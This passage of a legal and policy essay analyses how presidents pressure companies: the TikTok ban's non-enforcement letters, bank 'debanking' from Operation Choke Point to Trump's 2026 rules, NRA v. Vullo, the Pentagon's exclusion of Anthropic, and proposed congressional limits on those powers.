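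Trump had understandable reasons to want more time. The deadline fell the day before he took office, so he had not been able to negotiate a sale as president, and an abrupt shutdown would have cut off about 170 million Americans. A sale also needed China's approval. But Congress had foreseen that a sale might take longer and had provided for one extension, which would have made it lawful to serve TikTok for 90 days. Trump's orders instead left the ban in force and promised only that his administration would not enforce it. Rozenshtein called this "extremely weak sauce" in *Trump Issues Executive Order to Buy Time on TikTok Ban* (Hendrix, 2025).

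### The joint venture

A new joint venture took over the American app on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX hold 15 per cent each, and smaller investors own the rest. Trump had determined in September 2025 that the plan would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties carried it out.

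The government says the new company is independent. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, notes that Americans own most of the company and hold most of its board seats. The company is also retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

Critics reply that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. ByteDance's subsidiaries also run the app's advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and the head of its global TikTok business sits on the venture's board. The Act rules out "any cooperation" in operating the algorithm, and the licence is hard to reconcile with those words, though the government might answer that licensing software is different from helping to run it.

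Two shareholders in TikTok's competitors sued over the deal in March 2026, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. Their lawyer, Ballou, alleges that Trump rejected a bid $6 billion higher from investors who had not enriched him. Ballou says several of the winning investors, or their leaders, had given millions to Trump's political projects or invested billions in his businesses. If a court found that this was why they won, the sale would be a clear case of partisan capture, but no court has yet ruled on the claim.

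The government has asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the case, arguing in part that challengers had only 90 days to sue after Trump's determination in September 2025. By that count, the deadline passed in December, a month before the deal closed. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

The administration has also stopped applying an older ban. A December 2022 law told agencies to remove TikTok from government devices, along with any successor from a company "owned by" ByteDance. The Office of Legal Counsel decided that "owned" meant a controlling stake and that the law therefore did not cover the joint venture's app. It acknowledged the counterargument that Congress made an exception for divested apps in the 2024 law but not in the earlier one. It relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel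 for several key facts about the venture.

In August, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could use TikTok again. Congress had not changed the 2022 law, so a later administration's lawyers could interpret it more strictly and restore the ban with another memo.

### What Akamai could owe

Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of websites and videos, risked a large penalty when it resumed service to TikTok on 19 January 2025, relying at first on informal assurances. If a court held it responsible for all 170 million American users, the maximum penalty, at $5,000 per user, would be $850 billion, compared with Akamai's annual revenue of about $4 billion.

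No court is likely to order anything close to that. The $5,000 is the maximum per user, the Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the government would have to show how many people reached TikTok because of Akamai. But if it could prove this for only 1 per cent of users, or 1.7 million people, the maximum would still be $8.5 billion, about two years of Akamai's revenue. Even at $100 for each of those users, the company would owe $170 million.

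The usual five-year time limit applies to these penalties, as Above the Law pointed out soon after Trump's first order. Claims over Akamai's service on 19 January 2025 will therefore expire in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office, and claims over the last weeks before the joint venture will expire in January 2031. Akamai told investors in its February 2025 annual report that there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability".

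Akamai faces much less legal risk for its service to TikTok since January 2026, because Trump has made the finding that the Act requires. A court could still overturn that finding, and the Act does not say whether a later president may withdraw it.

### Whether the letters bind a later attorney general

The Justice Department tried to remove this risk by writing to the companies. Lawfare lists ten recipients, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 30 January 2025 the department promised not to enforce the Act for the first 75 days, and Apple and Google each replied.

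On 11 February Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple and Google that the Justice Department was also "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for that period. Techdirt's *Don’t Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed* plausibly suggests that she made this offer because a promise not to prosecute would not have satisfied them. Both companies returned TikTok to their stores within days.

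The companies did not all get the same protection. In a second round of letters from 5 April, included in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Bondi extended the waiver for Apple and Google to 19 June. She told Oracle, Akamai, Amazon and others that they had broken no law, but their letters contained no waiver. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is close to Trump, so the difference does not look like a reward for political friends.

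One of Bondi's two legal grounds for her position was that the attorney general controls the government's lawsuits and can settle them on terms that limit later officials. The attorney general does have this power, and few companies would settle if the next administration could reopen every case. The Office of Legal Counsel had accepted such settlements in 1999, under Clinton.

Bondi's other argument was constitutional. Trump had decided that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his duties in national security and foreign affairs, and she read the Act as leaving those powers untouched. If she was right, the companies never broke the law, and a later attorney general would have no violations to pursue.

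The companies could also argue that it would be unfair to punish them for believing the attorney general, who assured them in writing, by name, that their conduct was legal. Courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on such an assurance from an official.

In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) thinks a future administration would probably not be bound. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Supreme Court has let presidents override Congress in foreign affairs only in narrow circumstances, such as deciding which governments and borders to recognise. Bondi's reading also requires some ambiguity in the Act, but Congress had stated exactly when a president could delay the ban. Rozenshtein says courts usually reserve the defence of reliance on official advice for unsophisticated people facing unclear laws,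 whereas Apple and Google have expert lawyers and the Supreme Court had just upheld the Act.

The waivers also differ from ordinary settlements, which usually end a dispute about past conduct and require each side to give something up. Bondi waived penalties for months that had not yet happened, and the letters asked for no payment or admission in return. If an attorney general could do this freely, any president could suspend a law by forgiving violations in advance. The legal case for the waivers is therefore strongest for the weeks before 5 April 2025, because Bondi was giving up claims that already existed, and weaker for the months that followed.

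On balance, the critics have the better argument about the waivers, but the companies have a good chance of avoiding ruinous penalties. A judge who rejected Bondi's legal theory could still consider her letters when setting the penalties.

### A threat that passes to the next president

The Act survived a change of president better than Trump's 2020 order had. Trump could not revoke it, and he had to renew his promise not to enforce it every few months until ByteDance gave up most of the American business. But the Act did not force him to enforce it, and the Supreme Court generally does not let private citizens demand that the government prosecute someone else. Trump also tried to keep others from enforcing the ban. The White House's *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* described any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the Act as an encroachment on the executive's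 powers.

Trump could have changed his mind at any time in 2025, and Rozenshtein warned that this gave him "enormous leverage" over the companies on unrelated matters. There is no public evidence that Trump used the TikTok penalties this way. Until the claims expire, his successor will have similar leverage, because the companies cannot be sure that Bondi's letters would hold up in court.

A new attorney general could use the TikTok law against a company without winning a case, because opening an investigation would oblige the company to tell its investors about a possible penalty of many billions of dollars. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell AI and cloud services to the government, so a president who wanted new contract terms from them could raise TikTok during the negotiations.

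Such a president would face some political difficulty, since the companies had done what the previous president asked and Biden had not enforced the ban on his last day either. Suing every company that served TikTok would mean fighting much of the technology industry. Suing only Oracle would be easier, but Ellison's friendship with Trump would help Oracle argue that the government had singled the company out for its politics.

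## Pressure on banks to drop customers, from Obama to Trump

Congress banned TikTok by penalising the American companies it relied on. Bank regulators can put similar pressure on a business without a new law, because almost every business needs a bank and every bank needs to stay on good terms with its regulator. Republicans accused Barack Obama's officials of using this pressure against gun dealers and payday lenders, and later accused Joe Biden's of doing the same to cryptocurrency firms. Since January 2025 Trump's appointees have run most of the same agencies, so banking is a good test of whether a party reuses a power it has condemned.

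Outsiders rarely see this pressure because examiners' reports are confidential. Examiners review a bank's loans, rate its management and can delay its plans to expand, so a bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a customer has little reason to keep the account if an examiner objects. Since the 1990s examiners have also been able to cite "reputation risk", the danger that the public will think less of a bank because of its customers or activities. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made this one of its nine risk categories in 1995, according to the Federal Register (2026).

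### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed a new way to fight consumer fraud. Dishonest merchants need access to a bank to take money from people's accounts, and they often get it through a payment processor that handles transactions for many merchants. The lawyers planned to pursue the banks and processors that gave such merchants access, rather than each merchant separately. They called the plan Operation Choke Point. Between February and August 2013, the department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015).

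Much of the controversy concerned a list the FDIC published in 2011 in an article for bankers. It named more than 30 kinds of "high-risk" merchant, most of them legal, including payday lenders and sellers of guns, ammunition and tobacco. The Justice Department then included the list in the slide deck that introduced Choke Point, according to American Banker's *The Choking Continues After Choke Point*.

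Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee concluded in *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014) that the programme had forced banks to drop many lawful merchants. In a second report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), they published evidence from the agency's internal documents that senior officials had opposed payday lending on personal grounds and discussed how to make sure bankers saw the list and would "get the message".

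The FDIC's inspector general reached a milder conclusion after examining 23 banks. The auditors called the agency's part in Choke Point "inconsequential" and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. Bankers said they had felt no pressure to drop existing customers on the list, including gun and tobacco sellers, except for payday lenders. In those cases FDIC staff had used "moral suasion", or informal persuasion, and had twice written to banks citing reputation risk as their main concern. The auditors cleared five officials of pursuing personal agendas, but found that staff acted on a common understanding that the agency's leaders disliked payday lending.

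Both accounts have weaknesses. The House staff worked for the majority party and chose which emails to quote, while the auditors used a small sample and relied partly on what bankers would say about their own regulator. Together they show real pressure on payday lenders but offer much less evidence of a campaign against gun dealers. A cautious banker could still have read the list and closed a gun shop's account without hearing from a regulator. The pressure on payday lending began before Obama took office. The FDIC issued its first guidance on the subject in 2003, under George W. Bush, and by 2006 the few banks it supervised that made such loans had stopped.

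The auditors found the harshest pressure in a different business, loans that banks made against customers' expected tax refunds. In late 2009 and early 2010, the FDIC asked three banks for plans to end these loans. When they resisted, it sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather evidence against one of the banks. All three had stopped making the loans by April 2012. The inspector general found that the FDIC had acted within its legal authority, although the agency had never finished a policy statement explaining its objections.

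Obama's officials eased the pressure before he left office. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014 and stopped its staff from ending a customer's deposit account solely because of reputation risk. In August 2017 Trump's Justice Department told Congress that the Choke Point investigations were over and that it would not repeat the initiative, but that promise did not bind later administrations. Payday lenders had sued the regulators in 2014, but the FDIC settled in 2019 by restating its policies, so no court made a final ruling on whether the pressure had been unlawful.

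### The fair access rule and the crypto letters

Near the end of Trump's first term, the OCC tried to regulate banks' own choices about which customers to serve. Brian Brooks issued a "fair access" rule on 14 January 2021, his last day as acting comptroller. It would have required banks with more than $100 billion in assets to offer their services to everyone on proportionally equal terms. A bank could have refused a customer only under measurable risk standards that it had set in advance. Brooks was partly responding to banks that would not finance oil drilling in the Arctic. He relied for legal authority on the phrase "fair access to financial services", which a Democratic Congress had added to the OCC's duties in 2010.

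Biden's OCC suspended the rule two weeks later, before it was published in the Federal Register, and it never took effect. If Brooks had finished it a few months earlier, the new comptroller would have needed a new rulemaking to remove it. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) notes that Trump's later order covered a wider range of financial institutions.

Under Biden, crypto companies complained that banks were closing their accounts at regulators' urging, which they called "Operation Choke Point 2.0". Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, backed a lawsuit to obtain the FDIC's records, and in December 2024 the agency released letters from 2022 and 2023 in which it had asked roughly two dozen banks to pause crypto activities. Trump's acting FDIC chairman, Travis Hill, released 175 documents in February 2025 and said that banks interested in crypto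 had almost always met resistance.

These documents prove part of the complaint, that regulators discouraged banks from offering crypto products, such as a way for customers to buy bitcoin through a banking app. They are weaker evidence that regulators told banks to close crypto companies' ordinary accounts. In January 2023 the regulators had publicly said that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any class of customer, much as the FDIC had said after Choke Point, but a bank that had just received a letter about crypto products might reasonably have doubted this. The regulators also had good reasons for caution. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and customers then withdrew billions of dollars from Silvergate, a bank that served the industry.

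The Federal Reserve also kept its power to refuse crypto banks a "master account", which gives direct access to its payment system, and later officials will have the same discretion. In 2023 it refused one to Custodia, a crypto bank chartered in Wyoming. The Tenth Circuit held that the regional Reserve Banks may refuse an account even to a bank that is legally eligible for one, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026).

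### Trump's order on "debanking"

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he blamed regulators as well as banks, and called Choke Point a systematic effort to push banks away from disfavoured industries. He told regulators to remove reputation risk from their manuals within 180 days. He also told them to find banks that had refused or restricted customers because of their politics, their religion or a lawful business the bank disliked for political reasons. Banks that make government-backed small-business loans had to look for customers they had wrongly dropped and offer to take them back.

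The order allowed fines, but only for conduct that already broke the law. The federal law against discrimination in lending covers religion but not political opinion, so in political cases regulators would have to rely on broader laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress did not write to address political discrimination.

The OCC and FDIC turned the instruction on reputation risk into a regulation that took effect on 9 June 2026. The agencies may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, encourage it to close an account because of a customer's political or religious views, or use supervision to punish lawful political activity. They reasoned that examiners cannot predict public opinion, and that reputation ratings had not helped forecast bank failures. The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits on 23 February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's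 *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). In August the OCC and FDIC went further and told examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

The OCC meanwhile investigated the nine largest national banks, collecting some 420,000 pages of their documents and reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. On 14 October 2026 the comptroller, Jonathan Gould, announced "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated against customers. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes several cases. PNC refused a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned away a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from the bank's records. Capital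 One refused both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation.

Gould's evidence was less complete than his announcement suggested. The OCC acknowledged that it could not measure how common such refusals were, and in some cases it did not show that politics had caused a refusal. TD Bank, for example, had worried about the views of an anti-immigration group seeking a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. Banks must also screen customers for money laundering, which can look like discrimination to a customer who never learns the reason. The OCC accepted this but warned that banks could use the screening as a pretext.

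The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its own scrutiny of the nine banks the same day, as Ramos (2026) reported in *U.S. to Probe Major Banks Over Alleged Customer Discrimination Based on Beliefs*. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warned that the effort could test both the limits of the bureau's authority and its promise to avoid novel legal theories.

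### Ending the pressure or redirecting it

The 2026 regulation is the best evidence that Trump's officials have given up a power. It restricts the regulators and creates no obligations for banks, as the FDIC (2026) emphasised. It protects a Planned Parenthood clinic as fully as a gun shop. Gould says he is not forcing banks to serve every customer, only to judge each one by objective measures of risk.

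The investigation of the nine banks looks more like reuse. The OCC has said it will consider improper debanking when banks apply for licences (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). A banker who once worried that an examiner disliked payday lenders may now worry about turning down a coal company. Banks seem to have noticed the change. Brown reports that Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison customer after Trump returned to office, although the risk to the bank's reputation had hardly changed.

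Trump's officials have also been selective about whom they investigate. *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) notes that the OCC's preliminary findings, published in December 2025, did not examine how regulators had pressed banks under earlier administrations. The experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) thought the final report had political motives. Trump also has a personal interest in the issue. In January 2026 he sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, alleging that the bank had closed his accounts for political reasons, which JPMorgan denies.

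But a duty to treat customers alike is harder to abuse than pressure to drop them. A lawful business that wrongly loses its bank may have to close, while a bank that takes on an unwanted customer usually earns money from the account. The OCC also listed abortion-rights groups among the victims, which counts against a purely partisan explanation.

Trump's treatment of immigrants is harder to reconcile with the idea that he has ended the pressure. On 19 May 2026 he signed another order on banking, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says he told regulators to issue guidance on the credit risks of serving immigrants who lack permission to work. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the order does not require banks to ask every customer about immigration status. But Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Pressures Lenders to Account for Citizenship Status* (2026) describes it as pressure on banks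 to take citizenship into account. Berry's *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months, and that experts thought banks were responding to Trump's immigration policies.

The administration can answer that a borrower whom the government may deport is a credit risk, and that immigration status is neither a political belief nor a lawful line of business. That is a fair defence of caution in lending, but a weaker reason to close a savings account, which exposes the bank to no credit risk. Obama's officials also said they were dealing with real risks, and banks closed accounts that nobody had ordered them to close.

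On the whole, Trump's officials have limited pressure through reputation ratings but applied it through investigations. The limit should last longer than the rest of the programme. A Democratic president could revoke both orders immediately, but to repeal the OCC and FDIC regulation, new officials would have to explain why they rejected the agencies' finding that reputation ratings do not help predict bank failures. The investigations can change direction without such a process, so a Democratic comptroller could demand the same banks' records on abortion-rights groups or closed immigrant accounts.

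### NRA v. Vullo

The leading court case on this kind of pressure began with a Democratic state official, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. When a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she was already investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) sponsored for its members. Some of the policies broke New York law, for example by covering harm that a policyholder caused intentionally with a gun.

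According to the NRA, Vullo told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. In April she sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with such groups. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid millions of dollars in penalties and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance in New York. Vullo has denied wrongdoing and told the Washington Examiner that she was "immensely proud" of her department's work (*Supreme Court pushed to take up NRA free speech case*).

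On 30 May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise a group and urge others to drop it, but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges distinguish persuasion from a threat by looking at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Vullo could not defend herself just by showing that some of the insurance was illegal, because she might still have offered leniency in exchange for cutting off the NRA.

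The ruling protects speakers of every political view, and courts have since cited it in support of people on different sides, as Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* notes. But the justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true, and no court has since tried the case.

The NRA also failed to win damages from Vullo. Officials have "qualified immunity" from such claims unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unconstitutional. In July 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune, citing the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing insurance law against one company and suppressing another group's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The National Rifle Association (2026) objected in its reply brief that the same reasoning would protect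 an anti-abortion governor who bullied insurers into dropping an abortion-rights group. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

The Second Circuit's decision mattered because Vullo had left office years earlier, so the NRA could gain little from an order telling her to stop. A company under pressure from a federal official has an even weaker claim, since the Supreme Court held in Egbert v. Boule (2022) that people cannot sue federal officers personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. The company's best remedy is an early injunction, which helped Amazon and Xiaomi.

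### Pressure on an AI company's customers

Four days after the Supreme Court rejected the NRA's appeal, Pete Hegseth used the method at issue in Vullo against Anthropic. He banned contractors from dealing with the company, threatening firms that had no part in the dispute. Judge Lin later vacated the ban as retaliation, but Lockheed Martin had promised to comply before any court ruled, much as a bank might drop a customer after a warning from an examiner.

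An AI company may find such pressure easier to prove than a payday lender did. No federal agency confidentially supervises all of the company's customers, so an official who wants to reach them quickly may have to make a public threat, as Hegseth did. But an official can still privately call a large customer, and the AI company may never learn of it.

An AI company can also survive the loss of some customers more easily than most businesses can survive without a bank. Anthropic kept its consumers and the many companies that do no military work. When one bank drops a merchant, other banks may refuse it for the same reason, since the same few regulators oversee them. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to pressure on banks would be pressure on the cloud companies that supply its computing power, several of which depend on large federal contracts.

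Vullo would help an AI company less if officials could show that they were worried about how its product worked. The D.C. Circuit accepted that explanation when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems. Bank regulators have long given similar reasons, because a payday lender may really be defrauding people or a crypto firm may fail.

The 2026 banking regulation gives AI companies a small protection because it covers banks' contracts with suppliers as well as their dealings with customers. An examiner may not tell a bank to stop using Claude, or a model from Elon Musk's xAI, because the developer is unpopular, but may still object that the model is insecure or unreliable. No equivalent rule protects defence contractors' choice of AI supplier.

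## What Congress could change, and whether it would hold

Defence contractors have no equivalent of the banking regulation, and if the Pentagon wrote one, the next administration could repeal it. A statute would last longer because a president cannot repeal it alone. In spring 2026, according to the political news service Legis1, members of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee were planning to respond to the Anthropic dispute in the annual defence bill. House Democrats drafted limits on two of the powers that Pete Hegseth had used or threatened to use.

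### The failed change to the Defense Production Act

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that he promised would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against technology companies over contract disputes. The amendment failed, but it would probably have changed little in March, because Hegseth had already dropped his threat to use the Act and he excluded Anthropic under procurement laws instead. It would have helped the company only if its ban on retaliation had covered such exclusions as well as the use of the Act's powers.

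Such a ban would matter more to a company that the government cannot replace, such as SpaceX, and it would bind a president of either party. But Congress created the Act's priority orders partly for suppliers that do not want to sell on the government's terms, so a contested order will often follow a dispute over terms. A steelmaker that had argued with the navy over prices could claim that the next order was retaliation, and a judge would have to examine the navy's motives while the shipyard waited for its steel.

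### Whitesides's limits on section 3252

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed rewriting section 3252, the exclusion law that only the Pentagon can use. His amendment, in a set published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026), would protect domestic suppliers and other companies that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency has not found to be under foreign ownership, control or influence.

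| | Section 3252 now | With Whitesides's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The Pentagon consults procurement officials | They must also give a written recommendation |
| Written reasons | A finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same finding, with the evidence, the options considered and why each would not work |
| Warning to the supplier | None | Notice, an unclassified summary of the reasons and 30 days to respond |
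| Refusing the government's contract terms | Not mentioned | Not a permitted ground for exclusion |
| Emergencies | No exception needed | The Pentagon may act at once against an imminent threat, but must explain itself to Congress and notify the supplier within three days |

The most important change is the ban on excluding an American supplier for refusing contract terms. The emergency exception would let an official facing an imminent threat skip the warning, but it would not suspend this ban.

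If Whitesides's text had been law in March 2026, Hegseth could hardly have defended his section 3252 designation. Anthropic received notice the day after he signed it. He might have cited the war with Iran as an emergency, but he would still have needed a reason other than the company's refusal of his terms. The government's best answer to Anthropic's free speech claim was that it had acted because of that refusal. Under Whitesides's text, the government would have been admitting a violation by giving that answer.

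Even so, Anthropic would be in much the same position today. Judge Lin has already cancelled the section 3252 designation, and the Pentagon now keeps Claude out under section 4713, which the amendment does not touch. A defence secretary of either party could avoid the new limits by using section 4713, as the secretary does in the hypothetical exclusion of Starlink. Congress could close this gap by adding the same ban to section 4713 and stating that a supplier "manipulates" a product only through deceptive or hostile acts. Hegseth would then have needed different grounds to exclude Anthropic, as would a Democratic secretary seeking to exclude SpaceX.

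The Pentagon would have good reasons to resist, because a supplier's refusal of the government's terms can be a warning sign. The amendment would prevent the Pentagon from excluding a software company for refusing to let the military inspect its code. The Pentagon could stop buying from the company directly but would find it harder to keep the code out of other contractors' products. Congress could deal with this by allowing exclusion when a supplier refuses a security inspection, while protecting suppliers that object to how the military will use their products. That would not satisfy Hegseth, whose main complaint was about suppliers that object to military uses.

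The 30-day warning could also give a disloyal supplier time to copy data or hide its foreign ties. The emergency exception addresses most of this concern. The definition of a protected company is a bigger weakness because, read literally, it could cover a company under foreign influence that the counterintelligence agency has never reviewed.

### The defence bill in early December

Whitesides's text was one of 44 amendments in a package for the House committee's meeting on 4 June. The committee probably adopted the package, since a cybersecurity measure from it later appeared in the House bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Whitesides's text would limit one power to exclude companies, but another amendment in the package would widen the use of a different exclusion power. That amendment,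 by Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, would refer companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to a federal council for possible government-wide exclusion.

The defence bill then became caught up in a dispute about the war with Iran. House Armed Services Committee Democrats had praised the "strong bipartisan work" behind it in their *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. But in July Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). A week later the House passed its own bill by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The close vote therefore doesn't show what members thought of protecting suppliers.

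The Senate committee focused on another presidential power, buying shares in companies. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee's text would limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings. These limits would bind later defence secretaries, but if they covered only the Pentagon, they would not have stopped the Intel deal, which the Commerce Department negotiated.

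Other parts of the two bills would give the Pentagon more power over its suppliers. The Chamber of Commerce objects to a Senate section restricting share buybacks and dividends at companies with Pentagon procurement contracts. It also objects to sections in both bills that would presume the government has broad rights to technical data in whatever a contractor delivers, unless the contractor proves otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". Supporters of such data rules want the military to be able to maintain equipment without depending on its maker. The effect on an AI developer would depend largely on whether officials treated a model's inner workings as part of the delivery.

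On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence bill had "come together" and moved to combine it with a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so Whitesides's limits were still a House proposal. If the combined bill includes them, Trump could reject them only by vetoing the government's funding as well.

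### What a Democratic House could do

Democrats will control the House from 3 January 2027, but they cannot on their own narrow the government's powers over AI firms while Trump is president. Neither party will have the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto any bill, and Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

House committees will be able to investigate how the president uses his powers over AI firms. They can subpoena the Pentagon's records on Anthropic, question Hegseth and Emil Michael under oath, and examine whether other companies received similar threats. The administration may claim that some communications are privileged, as it did in the JEDI investigation, and a court fight over a subpoena could last until the next election. Hearings still make officials' reasons public, and a company often needs evidence of those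 reasons to prove retaliation.

The House also has leverage over bills the administration needs. Another short renewal of the Defense Production Act this month would leave the next one to a Democratic House. Liccardo or a colleague could then bring back the ban on retaliation as a condition of renewal.

A spending bill can also forbid an agency to use its money for a particular purpose. Since December 2014 Congress has used such a clause to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws. The clause has restrained presidents of both parties, and in United States v. McIntosh (2016) the Ninth Circuit let defendants use it to challenge their prosecutions. A similar clause could bar the Pentagon from spending money to exclude an American supplier for refusing contract terms. Congress would have to renew the clause each year and could drop it in a budget deal.

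Congress cannot reserve the right to cancel an exclusion on its own. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president may veto. But Congress could write a time limit into the exclusion laws, so that an order against an American company would lapse after a year unless Congress extended it. Hegseth could still have excluded Anthropic in March, but the exclusion would have ended the following spring. The risk is that a deadlocked Congress might let a supplier that really is dangerous back into military systems.

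The next two years may be a good time for such a bargain, because neither party knows who will win the presidency in 2028. A limit that took effect in January 2029 would not restrict Trump and would protect Republican-owned companies from a Democratic successor. Democrats would have to give up a power they might soon hold, and doing so will become harder if their candidate leads in the polls.

### Independent commissions

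Congress could also restrain a president by giving decisions about AI companies to officials he cannot easily dismiss. It has often created independent commissions for this purpose. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Its statute lets the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When this protection works, a new president has to keep most of his predecessor's commissioners until their terms end.

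The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative member of the trade commission. It has since narrowed that precedent. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), it struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to control those who use it.

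Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without accusing her of neglect or misconduct. That September the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let him keep her out of office while it considered, in Trump v. Slaughter, whether to overrule its 1935 decision in Humphrey's Executor. At the argument in December 2025, most of the justices appeared to favour his side. Congress would therefore be unwise to rely on removal protection to keep an AI commission independent.

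The Federal Reserve has the best claim to keep its protection from removal by the president. In a May 2025 order about two other agencies, the Supreme Court distinguished the Federal Reserve as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own history. An AI regulator that could license or ban products would look much more like the Federal Trade Commission. Older decisions let Congress protect some lower-ranking officials with limited duties, which might cover technical staff who test models but do not set policy.

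Congress can still require a commission to decide by majority vote, publish its reasons and hear from affected companies. It can also reserve seats for both parties, but a president who can fire the opposition's members may leave their seats empty. After Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission, only Republicans remained.

The democratic case for letting presidents dismiss regulators is that voters who dislike an AI policy can replace the president but cannot vote out a commissioner with five years left to serve. Regulators whom nobody can dismiss may also come to side with the industry they supervise. Without removal protection, though, a president taking office in 2029 could replace an AI commission's members within days and direct its powers at different companies.

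### A cabinet department or a court's approval

Two bills from autumn 2026 take nearly opposite approaches to this problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

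Presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, so each new president would gain full control of the department. A ban that applied to every developer would leave less room for favouritism than a power to approve models one at a time. But someone would have to decide which models had a "precursor" trait, and a partisan secretary could interpret the term strictly for one company and loosely for another.

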